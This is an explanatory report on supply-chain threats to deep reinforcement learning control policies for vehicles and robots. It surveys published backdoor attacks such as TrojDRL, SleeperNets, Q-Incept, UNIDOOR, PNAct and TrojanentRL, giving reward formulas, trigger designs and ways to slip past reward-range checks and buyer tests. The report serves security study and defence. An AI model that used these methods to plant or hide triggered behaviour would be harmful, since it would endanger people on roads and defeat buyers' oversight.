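# Security of deep reinforcement learning models from external suppliers on edge and GPU hardware

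## How a bought or downloaded control policy reaches a vehicle or robot

Deep reinforcement learning (DRL) trains a neural network by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. The trained network, called a policy, maps what a vehicle or robot observes to an action. Training a policy requires a simulator, a lot of computing time and engineers who know how to design rewards, so many organisations use one that someone else has trained. The supplier is whoever trained or delivered the policy, whether a company, a contractor or a stranger who uploaded a file to a public repository. The buyer is whoever deploys it, even if the download was free.

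The arrangement creates a security problem because a buyer can watch a supplied policy drive well for weeks and still not know how it will behave in a situation that an attacker prepared in advance. Several parties besides the supplier can also alter the policy, some before it reaches the machine and some afterwards.

### How a policy learns

A lane-keeping policy for a small delivery vehicle might receive a greyscale image from a forward camera ten times a second and turn each image into a steering command. In reinforcement learning, the image is called the state, the steering command is the action, and a number that scores the outcome is the reward. Strictly, one image shows only part of the vehicle's situation, but work on tampered policies often treats the observation as the state. The designer might award 1 point for every step inside the lane and end the episode when the vehicle leaves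 it.

Training searches for the policy π with the highest expected return, the sum of rewards over an episode with later rewards discounted. Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, write it as

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ], summed from t = 0 to t = T

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, T is the last step, E is the average over many episodes, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor of at least 0 and below 1. With γ = 0.99, a point 100 steps away counts as about 0.37 points. A very long drive inside the lane earns close to 100 points, while a drive that ends in the ditch after 50 steps earns about 39.5.

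At first the network steers almost at random, and the vehicle soon leaves the lane. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that actions followed by a high return become more likely. With proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm, the network outputs a probability for each action, which leaves room to try alternatives. Commercial training looks much the same. According to the chip company NVIDIA, developers who use its training tool AlpaGym define reward functions from a driving simulator's measurements, run the training and export the resulting weights.

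Nobody labels the images with correct steering angles during training. A buyer therefore has no labels to check the finished policy against and can judge it only by its return over many drives.

### What the supplier delivers

Weights alone are of no use. Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, found that a pretrained model package contains everything an ordinary software package does, such as code, dependencies and documentation, and adds weights, an architecture and performance figures. For the lane-keeping policy the delivery would include:

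- the weights, say one million numbers;
- the network definition, which fixes how many layers there are and how they connect;
- the input scaling, for example a division of every pixel value by 255 so that it falls between 0 and 1;
- the preprocessing code, which crops out the sky and shrinks the image;
- the settings, such as frame rate, steering limits and library versions.

A policy's weights and the code that loads them can come from different places. NVIDIA publishes the weights of its Alpamayo 1 driving model on Hugging Face, a public model repository, and the code on GitHub. Version 1.5 has separate licences for weights and code, according to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1.5 10B* (2026).

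The minor items on the list deserve as much suspicion as the weights. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, point out that an attacker can skew a model's inputs, and so its outputs, by altering a normalisation step during development or on the deployed system. In the lane-keeping case, an attacker could change the divisor from 255 to 128. Every image would then reach the model about twice as bright as in training, and a check of the weight file would not detect the change.

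A supplier may instead offer only an interface that takes an observation and returns an action. Security researchers call this black-box access, as opposed to white-box access, where the buyer can read the weights.

### Who buys, and how often

*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reasons for not training a policy in-house: training takes extensive interaction data, work on the reward function and a search for good training settings. Other developers lack the computing hardware. Three of the twelve engineers interviewed by Jiang and colleagues gave that reason for reusing models, but eleven of the twelve worked with language models, so the finding applies to control policies only by analogy.

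The clearest commercial cases are in cars, where Momenta, a Chinese autonomous-driving company, sells driver-assistance software to carmakers. Its R6 model learns partly by exploring new driving behaviour in simulation, according to the Shanghai government's *Six major carmakers signed up to Momenta technology* (2025). Momenta calls R6 the first mass-produced system in China to use reinforcement learning in an end-to-end design, where one model handles everything from perception to decisions. ChinaEVHome's *SAIC-GM Signs Deal with Momenta* (2025) reports that SAIC-GM, a General Motors joint venture, signed for R6 on 18 August 2025, with the Buick Electra L7 as the first car to carry it. The Audi E5 Sportback also uses R6, on an Orin-X chip, according to MarkLines' *Audi E5 Sportback hatchback adopts assisted driving system developed with Momenta*. NVIDIA makes the Orin-X, so the policy, chip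 and car come from three different companies. Momenta (2026) announced that R6's successor, R7, which trains inside a learned simulation of the world, entered mass production in April 2026.

NVIDIA gives away its driving models and reports more than 500,000 downloads for the Alpamayo family. It finished training one of them, Alpamayo 2 Super, with reinforcement learning, and that model's licence permits commercial use, modification and redistribution. In October 2026 the company announced Alpamayo 2 Edge, a 2-billion-weight version small enough to run inside a car. Reinforcement learning in simulation raised its driving performance by 48.9% over the best earlier version trained without it, according to NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026).

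Volvo Cars and the ride-hailing company Bolt have chosen NVIDIA's Alpamayo Stack driving software, and Bolt plans at least 25,000 robotaxis in Europe, according to the Chinese news report *英伟达GTC柏林扩大欧洲自动驾驶合作* (凤凰网, 2026). Potter noted in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* that none of the European projects was yet running as a full commercial service on public roads in October 2026.

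Robot users can get trained models from something closer to an app store. In December 2025 the Chinese manufacturer Unitree announced a platform where users upload models trained for dance, martial arts or labour movements and others install them with one click, according to the Hangzhou government's *Humanoid robots get an app store, lowering barrier to play, creativity* (2025). CnTechPost's *Unitree opens UniStore platform to accelerate humanoid robot app ecosystem* (2026) reports that the store opened in May 2026 for the company's G1 humanoid. Reinforcement learning is a common way to train such movements, but it is unclear how the uploaders trained theirs.

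Nobody seems to have counted how many vehicles and robots run a bought or downloaded control policy. Momenta's systems were in more than a million vehicles by July 2026, according to IT之家's *Momenta自动驾驶方案搭载量破百万，合作奔驰宝马奥迪等品牌* (2026), but that total covers every version. Nearly 300,000 of those vehicles predate R6, so perhaps 700,000 at most left the factory with a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and software updates make even that figure uncertain. Download counts are even weaker evidence, since one engineer can download a model ten times and never put it in a vehicle. Buying a driving policy seems to be ordinary practice in the car industry, but there is little evidence that freely downloaded policies already control machines in commercial service.

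### From source code to the machine

Vyas and colleagues divide the development of a DRL policy into stages adapted from a general framework for software supply chains. The lane-keeping supplier starts at the source stage by copying a reference program or an already trained policy from a public repository. The components stage covers the learning library, the simulator interface, and the buffer that holds recent driving experience during training. The build stage is the training run. Packaging puts weights and descriptive data into a compressed file. The last stage is the deployment environment, where the buyer tests and uses the policy.

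Engineers change borrowed components as little as possible because even small edits can ruin training, so few people read them closely. Vyas and colleagues call the earliest compromised stage the "point of infection". If a corrupted library spoiled the training, the point of infection was when the supplier installed the library, and retraining with the same library would cause the same problem.

The policy is usually converted between packaging and deployment, and this step needs separate attention because it changes the policy. The buyer may train a smaller model to imitate the delivered one (distillation) or train the delivered model further on the buyer's own data (fine-tuning). Hugging Face's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* lists both among the popular uses of Alpamayo 2 Super. Engineers then translate the network into a format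 that suits the target chip and often quantise it, storing each weight with fewer bits, for example 8 instead of 32. Smith and Ingram warn that changing the format can introduce inconsistencies, errors or malicious modifications.

Buyers accept this because a vehicle must react quickly. NVIDIA reports that Alpamayo 2 Edge, run with the company's optimisation software, takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to get from camera image to planned path. At 50 km/h a car covers more than two metres in that time. After optimisation, the program that drives the vehicle differs from the file the supplier published, so testing that file gives only limited information about the program. Installation follows, often over a wireless link, and every later update puts a new policy through the same steps.

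### The hardware at the end of the path

A policy may run on hardware ranging from a rented graphics processor (GPU) to a chip that costs a few dollars or less. This table gives typical orders of magnitude.

| Target | Memory | Usual precision of weights | Sharing | Physical exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre GPU | Tens of gigabytes to several hundred | 32 or 16 bits, sometimes 8 or fewer | Often other customers | Low: a guarded building |
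| Workstation GPU | About 8 to 100 gigabytes | 32 or 16 bits | The owner's other programs, sometimes colleagues | Moderate: an office or laboratory |
| Embedded GPU, such as NVIDIA Jetson or DRIVE | About 4 to 128 gigabytes, usually in common with the main processor | 16 or 8 bits, sometimes fewer | Other functions of the same machine | High: it travels with the vehicle or robot |
| Microcontroller | Kilobytes to a few megabytes | 8 bits | Usually nothing but the device's own firmware | High: often a bare chip on a reachable board |
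| Custom chip | From megabytes on the chip to gigabytes beside it | Set by the designer, often 8 bits or fewer | Depends on the design | Depends on where it sits |

Storing a policy's weights at lower precision takes less memory. The lane-keeping policy's million weights take 4 megabytes at 32 bits each and 1 megabyte at 8 bits, which can determine whether the policy fits on a microcontroller. Alpamayo 2 Edge would need 8 gigabytes at 32 bits and 2 gigabytes at 8 bits, too much for any microcontroller.

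Computers shared with strangers tend to be harder to reach physically. In a data centre, a stranger's program may run on the same GPU, but the stranger can't open the case. An edge device, meaning a computer inside or near the machine it controls, seldom runs strangers' programs, but anyone who buys, rents or steals the robot can open it. The data centre still matters to a buyer whose policy ends up in a vehicle, because much of the training, conversion and testing happens there.

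### Backdoors and how researchers measure them

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a policy that acts normally until a particular signal, the trigger, appears. For a trigger in an image or a list of sensor readings, Vyas and colleagues write the triggered state s̃ as

s̃ = (1 − m) ∘ s + m ∘ Δ

The normal state is s, Δ holds the trigger's values, and ∘ means multiplication position by position. The mask m has a 0 or a 1 for every position, and the trigger's pixels replace the original ones only where m is 1. For the lane-keeping policy, m might be 1 on a three-by-three square in a corner of the image, with Δ equal to 1 (pure white) there. A white sticker in that corner of the camera's view could approximate this trigger.

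The formula does not cover every trigger. Chen and colleagues study triggers that are sequences of another agent's actions, sometimes lasting tens or hundreds of steps. They treat the image patch as the special case of a sequence with one step. For the delivery vehicle, a longer trigger could be a car ahead braking twice and then drifting left.

Three measures recur in the experiments. Clean performance is how well the tampered policy does without the trigger, relative to an untampered one. The drop in return is the share of its return that the tampered policy loses when the trigger appears. Attack success rate, as Vyas and colleagues define it, is the proportion of actions in triggered episodes that match the attacker's chosen action; other papers define it differently. Suppose an untampered lane-keeping policy averages a return of 100, and a tampered one averages 97 normally and 40 when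 the trigger sticker is in view. Clean performance is 97% and the drop in return is about 59%. If the attacker's chosen action is to steer hard left, and the vehicle does so on 9 of every 10 steps in triggered episodes, the attack success rate is 90%.

An attack with a low success rate can cut the return as much as one with a high success rate. Vyas and colleagues compared several attacks on policies for the video game Space Invaders. One had a success rate of 100% and the earlier attack TrojDRL only 27%, but both cut the return by 73%. Since the game offers six actions, random play would match the attacker's choice about 17% of the time, so a reader who saw only the 27% might dismiss TrojDRL as little better than chance.

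One reason such a gap is possible is that in sequential control, a steering policy's action helps determine what it sees next, whereas an image classifier's mistake on one photograph doesn't affect which photograph comes next. If the delivery vehicle, 1.8 metres wide, is travelling at 50 km/h in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, one bad command that turns it five degrees off course leaves about 0.7 seconds before it crosses the line. The following images show the road at an angle that may have been rare in training, so the next command may be poor as well.

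Most single errors do no lasting harm because a sound policy steers back on course. But an attacker who controls the trigger can choose when the error happens, such as when a lorry is approaching. Such an event would barely change an average over thousands of ordinary drives.

### Who could interfere

The parties along the path have very different reach. Each row of the table below assumes an attacker who holds only that one position, but a real company can hold several. NVIDIA, for example, offers the driving model, the software that optimises it and the computer that runs it. A carmaker that uses all three has fewer firms to vet, but also fewer independent checks if something goes wrong at NVIDIA.

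| Possible attacker | Can touch | Normally cannot touch |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Training data, rewards, simulator, weights, code and documentation | The buyer's private tests, the chip, and the scene before the camera unless an accomplice supplies the trigger |
| Library author | Any data that passes through the library during training or operation | The supplier's own training script and the choice of task |
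| Re-uploader | The finished weights, the accompanying code and the package, which may hide a malicious file | The original training run and its data |
| Co-tenant on a GPU | Shared hardware, and through its flaws perhaps another customer's weights in memory | The supplier's files, the training process, and devices outside the data centre |
| Person holding the device | Storage, memory chips, wiring and sensors of that one unit | The original training, and other units unless they share keys or passwords |
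| Chip maker | Circuits and built-in firmware | Training data and rewards, and usually any knowledge of which policy the chip will run |

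## Backdoors trained into the policy by its supplier

A supplier sets the training data, the rewards and the simulator, so it can teach a policy a second behaviour alongside the one the buyer ordered. Most published attacks follow the same steps. The attacker picks a trigger and a target action. For a driving policy, these might be a white square in the corner of the camera image and a hard left turn. During training, the attacker inserts the trigger into a small share of the observations and changes the rewards at those steps to favour the target action, so the policy learns to take that action when the trigger appears. The rewards at other steps are unchanged or nearly unchanged, so the policy also learns to drive.

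The hard part is rewarding the target action enough for the policy to learn it without degrading the rest of the policy's behavior. Researchers have worked on this since 2019, mostly in video games and simulators.

### TrojDRL and BadRL

The first demonstration was *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019; conference version 2020). Its strongest attacker is a company that trains a policy for a client. Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues trained policies for six Atari games and used a three-by-three patch in the top left corner of the screen as the trigger. On triggered steps, the attacker also chose the action, picking the target action half the time, with a reward of +1, and some other action the rest of the time, with a reward of −1.

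The penalties are there because of the way the algorithm learns. TrojDRL attacks actor-critic algorithms, which train a second network to estimate V(s), the return to expect from state s. They strengthen an action according to its advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s. If every action earned a high reward while the patch was on screen, V would rise as well and no action would have an advantage. The penalties keep V low, which gives the target action a clear advantage.

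Kiourti and colleagues needed to tamper with only 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%. The policies then chose the target action 99% to 100% of the time when the patch was on screen. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle, a tampered policy lost a life after an average of 24 states with the patch on screen, compared with 723 for an untampered policy. The ball returns to the paddle about every 20 states, so the tampered policy tended to miss almost at once. Without the patch, it lasted about as long as the untampered policy.

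A weaker attacker, who could change observations and rewards but not actions, did almost as well in Breakout (26 states). An attack that rewarded random actions instead of a single target action also did almost as well (20 states).

BadRL (Cui et al., 2024) tries to place the trigger in the states where the attacker's target action would do the most harm. According to *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024), the attacker first trains a separate network on the same task to estimate which states these are, then poisons only those. BadRL can also tune the trigger pattern to the policy. Rathbun and colleagues object that the attacker would need full access to the victim's training environment. This objection is fair for an outside attacker, but a supplier already has that access.

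Being selective can weaken the attack, however. In Highway Merge, a simplified motorway simulation, few states qualified as harmful enough, and the policy took BadRL's target action only 0.2% of the time. Rathbun and colleagues tested a version with a hand-made trigger, so the full attack might do better.

### Why fixed rewards can fail

TrojDRL pays a fixed reward of +c for the target action and −c for anything else, with c = 1. But the training algorithm also counts what happens next. In a triggered state it compares these two sums:

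- target action: c + γV(state after the target action)
- other action: −c + γV(state after the other action)

The target action wins only if 2c is larger than γ times the difference between the two next-state values.

Suppose the lane-keeping vehicle sees the trigger on a straight road. A hard left turn, the target action, leads to a state worth 10 because the vehicle will probably leave the lane soon. Normal steering leads to a state worth 15. With γ = 0.99 and c = 1, the target action is worth 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9 and normal steering is worth −1 + 0.99 × 15 = 13.85, so the policy keeps steering normally and does not learn the backdoor.

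The value of c that the attacker needs depends on the state. Here, any value above 2.475 is enough. But if a hard left would put the vehicle in a ditch, a state worth 0, while normal steering leads to a state worth 90, c must exceed 44.55, even though the task normally gives only 1 point per step.

Large bonuses also distort ordinary driving. Rathbun and colleagues describe a task with a short and a long route to the same goal. The long route passes through more states, so it offers more chances to encounter the trigger and collect a bonus. A policy trained with these bonuses learns to take the long route even when no trigger is present, which a buyer might notice. Rathbun and colleagues also construct a task where no value of c is large enough to make the policy take the target action, because refusing it once leads to an endless series of further bonuses that also grow with c.

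### Rewards that cancel the future

SleeperNets replaces the fixed reward in triggered states with one that depends on the next state s′:

r′ = 1[a = a⁺] − γV(s′)

The term 1[a = a⁺] equals 1 if the policy takes the target action a⁺, and 0 otherwise. V(s′) is the current policy's expected return from the next state s′. When the training algorithm evaluates an action, it adds γV(s′) to the reward, which cancels the −γV(s′) already there. The target action is therefore worth 1 and every other action 0, regardless of what follows.

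In the example, the reward is now 1 − 9.9 = −8.9 for the hard left and 0 − 14.85 = −14.85 for normal steering. Once the algorithm adds the discounted value of the next state, the totals are 1 and 0, so training favours the hard left. The same happens in the ditch case, where the rewards are 1 and −89.1 and the totals are again 1 and 0.

A triggered state is now worth at most 1, so the policy might learn to avoid whatever leads to it. To prevent this, SleeperNets also adjusts the reward on the step before, so that the action that led there keeps the value it had before the tampering. If the state would have been worth 15 without the trigger and is worth 1 with it, the attacker adds 0.99 × (15 − 1) = 13.86 to the previous reward.

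Rathbun and colleagues prove that under this scheme, a policy is optimal in triggered states exactly when it takes the target action with probability 1. They also prove that in normal states, a policy is optimal under the tampered rewards exactly when it is optimal in the original task. An algorithm that finds the best policy would therefore learn both the backdoor and the original task, with no trade-off between them.

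The proofs assume that triggered states never occur naturally and that the attacker knows V exactly. In practice, the attacker estimates V after each episode from the rewards that followed each step. Neural networks also seldom reach a true optimum, so the theorems explain why the attack should work but don't guarantee it for a particular policy.

The experimental results were still close to the theory. Rathbun and colleagues tested six simulated tasks: two Atari games, a car race, highway merging, a small robot car and Bitcoin trading. They put the trigger into every observation of an episode and measured how often the policy chose the target action. SleeperNets achieved a rate of 100% on all six tasks, with clean performance of at least 96.5%. The attacker tampered with at most 0.5% of observations during training, and with only 0.0006% in the trading task because the attack paused whenever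 it was already succeeding. TrojDRL, which uses fixed rewards, reached 57% in highway merging. In the car race it reached 73%, but clean performance dropped to 27%, so any buyer who tested that policy would have rejected it.

Tampering with such a tiny share of training steps matters most to an intruder who wants to stay hidden. A supplier trains the policy on its own computers, so it could tamper with many more steps, as long as the policy still performs well when the backdoor isn't triggered.

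### When the rewards must stay within limits

A reward of −89.1 stands out in a task that gives 1 point per step. In the Atari game Qbert, where rewards range from 0 to 1, the TrojDRL and SleeperNets attacks produced rewards between −5 and +6. A simple range check would detect such abnormal rewards, and many training programs already clip rewards to fixed limits.

Limits on the size of rewards can defeat the attacks described so far. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) gives a small example with rewards between 0 and 1. The sensible action leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 on every later step, for a discounted total of γ/(1 − γ), or 99 when γ = 0.99. The target action ends the episode, and the attacker can offer a bonus of at most 1 for it, which is too little to make it the better choice.

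The Q-Incept attack gets around the limit by falsifying the record of what the policy did. It searches finished episodes for steps where the policy chose an especially good action. At those steps, it inserts the trigger into the stored observation, replaces the stored action with the target action and sets the reward to the highest value seen so far. For the delivery vehicle, the record of a well-driven bend would show a white square and a hard left, followed by a long drive with high rewards. In the small example, the target action would be worth 1 + 99 = 100 and the sensible action 99.

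This table shows attack success rates from the two papers, with the maximum share of tampered steps in brackets. "Free" means the attacker could set rewards of any size.

| Simulated task | SleeperNets, free rewards | SleeperNets, limited rewards | Q-Incept, limited rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 100% (0.03%) | 100% (0.1%) | 100% (0.1%) |
| Qbert | 100% (0.03%) | 55.6% (0.3%) | 100% (0.3%) |
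| Safety Car | 100% (0.5%) | 87.0% (0.1%) | 100% (0.1%) |
| Highway Merge | 100% (0.5%) | 1.5% (10%) | 61.6% (10%) |

Q-Incept also reached 100% success in the games Frogger and Pacman by poisoning 0.3% of steps, and 93% in CAGE-2, a network-defence simulation, by poisoning 1%. When Rathbun and colleagues left out the false actions, success in CAGE-2 fell below 5%. The attack's success therefore seems to come mostly from the false actions, rather than from the choice of steps or the rewards.

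Highway Merge resisted even Q-Incept. The task gives only positive rewards, so the attacker cannot punish the agent for refusing the target action. A crash also ends the episode at once, so a wrong merge loses the agent a lot of reward. Breakout is easier to poison because standing still for a moment usually does no harm. Target actions that do serious harm thus tend to be harder to implant, at least for an attacker with limited rewards.

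A dishonest supplier can ignore all these limits, since it runs the training program and the buyer never sees the rewards. Q-Incept matters more when the attacker is an intruder or a dishonest employee at an honest supplier. It would also matter if buyers began to ask for training logs, because the rewards in those logs would look normal.

### One method for many tasks

An attacker who uses fixed rewards has to find a suitable value for each task. In *UNIDOOR*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried different values of TrojDRL's reward on 38 backdoors in six tasks and found none that worked in every case. A larger reward strengthened the backdoor but weakened the policy's ordinary behaviour.

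UNIDOOR adjusts the backdoor reward during training. It first trains the policy without the backdoor, because a backdoor is simpler to learn than the real task and could otherwise dominate. Then it tracks clean performance and attack success, raising the backdoor reward when attack success lags and lowering it when clean performance drops. Once the backdoor works, it narrows the range of possible rewards until a single value remains.

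Ma and colleagues tested UNIDOOR with 53 backdoors on 11 tasks, including some with simulated robots and some with groups of cooperating or competing agents. For policies with one backdoor, UNIDOOR averaged 94% clean performance and 85% attack success, compared with 91% and 58% for TrojDRL's reward rule. With several backdoors in the same policy, UNIDOOR's attack success fell to 68%. Performance changed little whether the attacker altered one stored step in 16 or one in 64. Ma and colleagues did not compare UNIDOOR with SleeperNets, so it is unclear which is better.

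Many of these tasks have continuous actions, such as a motor torque. A policy may almost never try the target action by chance, so the attacker has almost nothing to reward. UNIDOOR therefore writes the target action, with a little random noise, into some of the stored steps. Without this tampering, its combined score on the simulated robots dropped from 0.87 to 0.45. The score averages clean performance and attack success, and penalizes imbalance between them.

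Ma and colleagues call these backdoors action-level, because each trigger produces one action. A policy-level backdoor instead switches the policy to different behaviour, such as driving to another destination. Action-level backdoors leave more decisions until after training, since an attacker with one trigger for "left" and one for "right" could combine them in ways that nobody planned during training. In a simulated moon landing, holding a single trigger active reduced the average score from 238 to −859, far worse than random control.

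They also tried adding backdoors to policies that were already well trained, as someone might do before re-uploading a downloaded policy. For a simulated two-legged walker, the success rate was 33%, compared with 89% when they added the backdoor during the original training. Networks seem to become harder to change as they train, which gives the original supplier an advantage over anyone who tampers with the policy later.

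### Policies trained under safety constraints

Some developers use safe reinforcement learning, which gives a policy two scores: a reward for doing the task and a cost for dangerous behaviour. The total cost must stay below a limit. *PNAct* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this method doesn't rule out a backdoor that causes danger.

PNAct leaves the rewards alone and works directly on the actions. The attacker first trains two ordinary policies, a safe one that respects the cost limit and an unsafe one that only chases reward. A third policy then learns from both. In normal states, training pulls its actions towards those of the safe policy and pushes them away from those of the unsafe one. In triggered states the directions are reversed. For an action with positive example a⁺ and negative example a⁻, the attacker minimises

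L = λJ(π(s), a⁺) − (1 − λ)J(π(s), a⁻)

where π(s) is the action of the third policy, J measures how far apart two actions are, and λ sets how much weight the positive example gets.

Guo and colleagues tested three simulated robots that had to reach a goal without entering hazard zones. The trigger, five vases arranged in a cross, appeared in 4% to 20% of episodes. In one typical case, the average cost was 24.9 without the trigger, just under the limit of 25, and 48.1 with it. The average reward also rose, from 19.8 to 23.2, because the robot took shortcuts through the hazard zones.

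The harm from a backdoor is usually measured by the drop in return. Because this backdoor raises reward, it would look harmless or even helpful by that measure. For example, a buyer who monitors only the task score of a delivery vehicle would see an improvement because the vehicle arrives early.

The results are less consistent than the averages suggest. The attack succeeded in 40 of the 45 combinations of robot, training method and trigger frequency by Guo and colleagues' own criteria, but those criteria compare only averages. The performance lost to the trigger varied between episodes, often by as much as the average loss. For the four-legged robot, the trigger sometimes made almost no difference, especially when it had been rare in training.

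### Triggers that look like ordinary observations

The lidar trigger in SleeperNets' robot-car task shows four vases around the car, although the simulated world contains only one. No arrangement of real objects could produce that reading, so the attacker would have to alter the data between the sensor and the policy. Researchers call such a trigger out-of-distribution. An in-distribution trigger could occur naturally in the policy's surroundings, and an attacker may be able to stage it without touching the machine. (Making a staged trigger work with real cameras and weather is a separate problem.)

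Ashcraft and Karra introduced the idea in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (2021) and hypothesised that such triggers would be harder to detect. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes a similar move away from image patches. After early successes, the programme's evaluation team had mixed results with more ambitious backdoors, including ones that involved several agents and "treacherous turns", where a policy behaves well until circumstances change.

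In 2025 researchers trained backdoored policies in four simulated environments, three of them with in-distribution triggers. In one of these, Randomized LavaWorld, an agent crosses a grid with ten randomly placed squares of lava. The researchers chose a cross of five lava squares as the trigger, a pattern that can also appear by chance. The backdoored policy was meant to reach the goal as usual but walk into the lava when a cross appeared. To train it, the researchers ran ten copies of the environment in parallel, and in two of them they inserted the trigger and reversed the rewards.

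Tampered policies were much harder to learn than ordinary ones. All 496 untampered policies reached a 95% success rate at the normal task, but only 99 of the 741 tampered ones (13%) reached that rate on the triggered behaviour. The same approach worked 239 times out of 240 for a simulated robot car with lidar. The trigger was a pair of blocks that moved with the car, staying in fixed positions beside it. When they appeared, the car drove to a hazard instead of its goal.

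A low success rate in training backdoors gives a buyer limited protection, because the supplier can train hundreds of policies, discard those in which the backdoor failed and deliver one in which it works.

The backdoors also activated when the exact trigger was absent. In Colorful Memory, the agent has to remember an object and later pick the matching one, and the trigger is a particular sequence of wall colours. Nine wall squares in six colours allow about ten million patterns, so the exact trigger would rarely appear by accident, but the tampered policies also misbehaved when the colours were similar. The researchers reduced these false alarms by adding patterns close to the trigger to the training, with normal rewards. A supplier could do the same so that a buyer is less likely to discover the backdoor by accident during tests.

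### Another agent's movements as the trigger

An attacker may control one of the other participants in a competitive game or in traffic. BackdooRL (Wang et al., 2021) uses a sequence of the opponent's actions as the trigger. The victim has to observe its opponent anyway, so the attacker does not need to place an object or alter a sensor reading.

BackdooRL plants a policy-level backdoor. According to Ma and colleagues, it combines policies by behaviour cloning, which means training a network to copy the actions of existing policies. After the trigger sequence, the victim switches to a different policy. The network needs some form of memory to recognise the trigger, because no single observation contains the whole sequence. For example, a policy that reacts only to the current camera image could not recognise a car ahead that brakes twice and then drifts left, unless the supplier also feeds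 it several past images.

Rathbun and colleagues point out that this approach requires complete control of training. The supplier has that control, but *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) describes a related attack by an attacker who provides only a training opponent.

### Would a supplier need a backdoor at all?

A supplier with full control of training seems to have easier ways to do harm than an attack that requires estimating the value of every next state. It could deliver a bad policy, hide a few lines in the accompanying code that turn the wheel when a white square appears, or put a harmful change into a later update.

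Most of the backdoor attacks manipulate rewards because they assume an attacker who can alter the training data but does not control the whole training process. A supplier does control it, and can train the policy directly on the actions it wants, as PNAct does. Results from reward-based attacks therefore probably understate what a supplier could achieve.

However, the alternatives to a backdoor also have drawbacks. A generally bad policy fails the buyer's tests. Hidden code is easier to write than a backdoor, but a programmer can read it, and it disappears if the buyer replaces the supplier's software. A programmer can't find a backdoor by reading the policy's weights, and it normally remains when the software is replaced because it is stored in those weights. A backdoor's effects can also look accidental, since policies without backdoors make strange mistakes too.

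The attacker may also be someone other than the supplying company. Ma and colleagues list an employee who tampers with the employer's policy and an outside contractor who handles the training. Rathbun and colleagues consider an intruder on the training server. They cite 5,175 data breaches from a Verizon report to argue that break-ins are common, but that figure is weak evidence of how often intruders reach a training run. All of these attackers are most likely to avoid detection if the policy performs well and passes the supplier's own checks.

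The objection applies most strongly to a supplier that keeps control after the sale. A company that sends monthly updates, or runs the policy on its own servers, can change the policy's behaviour at any time, so it has little use for a trigger. A contractor or an anonymous uploader usually loses access at delivery, and a backdoor is one of the few ways it can still influence the policy.

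## Backdoors added through software libraries, edited weights and supplied training partners

A policy can contain a backdoor even when its supplier and its buyer are both honest. An outsider may have tampered with a library the supplier used, edited the finished weights and uploaded them again, or provided an opponent for the policy to train against. Vyas and colleagues built TrojanentRL, which attacks through a library, and InfrectroRL, which edits the weights. *Fox in the Henhouse* describes SCAB (supply-chain backdoor), which works through the opponent. None of these attacks requires breaking into the computer used for training.

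### A tampered store of training experience

A rollout buffer stores recent training experience. For each step, it records what the policy observed, what it did and what reward followed, and the learning algorithm uses these records to adjust the weights. The buffer normally comes with the reinforcement learning library.

TrojanentRL replaces the buffer with a malicious version that poisons a tiny share of steps much as TrojDRL does, by adding a white patch to the corner of the image and altering the rewards. An honest supplier of the lane-keeping policy could therefore write a sensible reward function, use a good simulator and still produce a vehicle that turns hard left when a white square appears in the image. The buffer stays on the supplier's computer because the finished policy doesn't need it, but the backdoor is already in the policy's weights.

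Vyas and colleagues trained policies on six Atari games for 80 million steps each and tampered with 0.020% to 0.025% of the steps. They compared their two attacks with TrojDRL and BadRL over 150 episodes. Each table cell gives the attack success rate followed by the drop in return, both in per cent.

| Game | TrojDRL | BadRL | TrojanentRL | InfrectroRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 99 / 88 | 100 / 100 | 97 / 100 | 99 / 100 |
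| Breakout | 27 / 53 | 90 / 95 | 30 / 41 | 100 / 99 |
| Qbert | 33 / 75 | 50 / 74 | 31 / 71 | 100 / 100 |
| Space Invaders | 27 / 73 | 100 / 96 | 23 / 78 | 100 / 73 |
| Seaquest | 99 / 98 | 100 / 95 | 97 / 99 | 100 / 98 |
| Beam Rider | 100 / 93 | 100 / 80 | 100 / 92 | 100 / 76 |

TrojanentRL's success rate varied widely between games. It was 97.2% in Pong but 29.86% in Breakout, little more than the 25% expected from random play among four actions. As with TrojDRL, the attack could still do considerable harm when its success rate was low. In Breakout, Qbert and Space Invaders, the tampering seems to have trained the policy to play badly when the patch appears, but not to take one particular action. This would be enough for an attacker who wants to cause a crash, but not for one who needs a specific action such as a left turn.

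Clean performance ranged from 76% in Seaquest to 100% in Pong. A buyer who knew the expected Seaquest score would probably notice a drop of about a quarter.

The comparison with TrojDRL needs some caution, because TrojDRL reached only 27% in Breakout here, while Kiourti and colleagues reported 99% to 100% for their strongest version. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, measured 98.5% for TrojDRL in the same game, though they tampered with about twelve times as many steps. Vyas and colleagues liken TrojanentRL to a weaker version of TrojDRL that doesn't change the policy's actions. If they also used that version as their baseline, matching it is a modest achievement.

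### Does the backdoor survive retraining?

Vyas and colleagues say that TrojanentRL's backdoor survives full retraining, but they did not test this. They infer it from the assumption that engineers will retrain the policy with the same library, which would corrupt the new policy even if its network had a different architecture.

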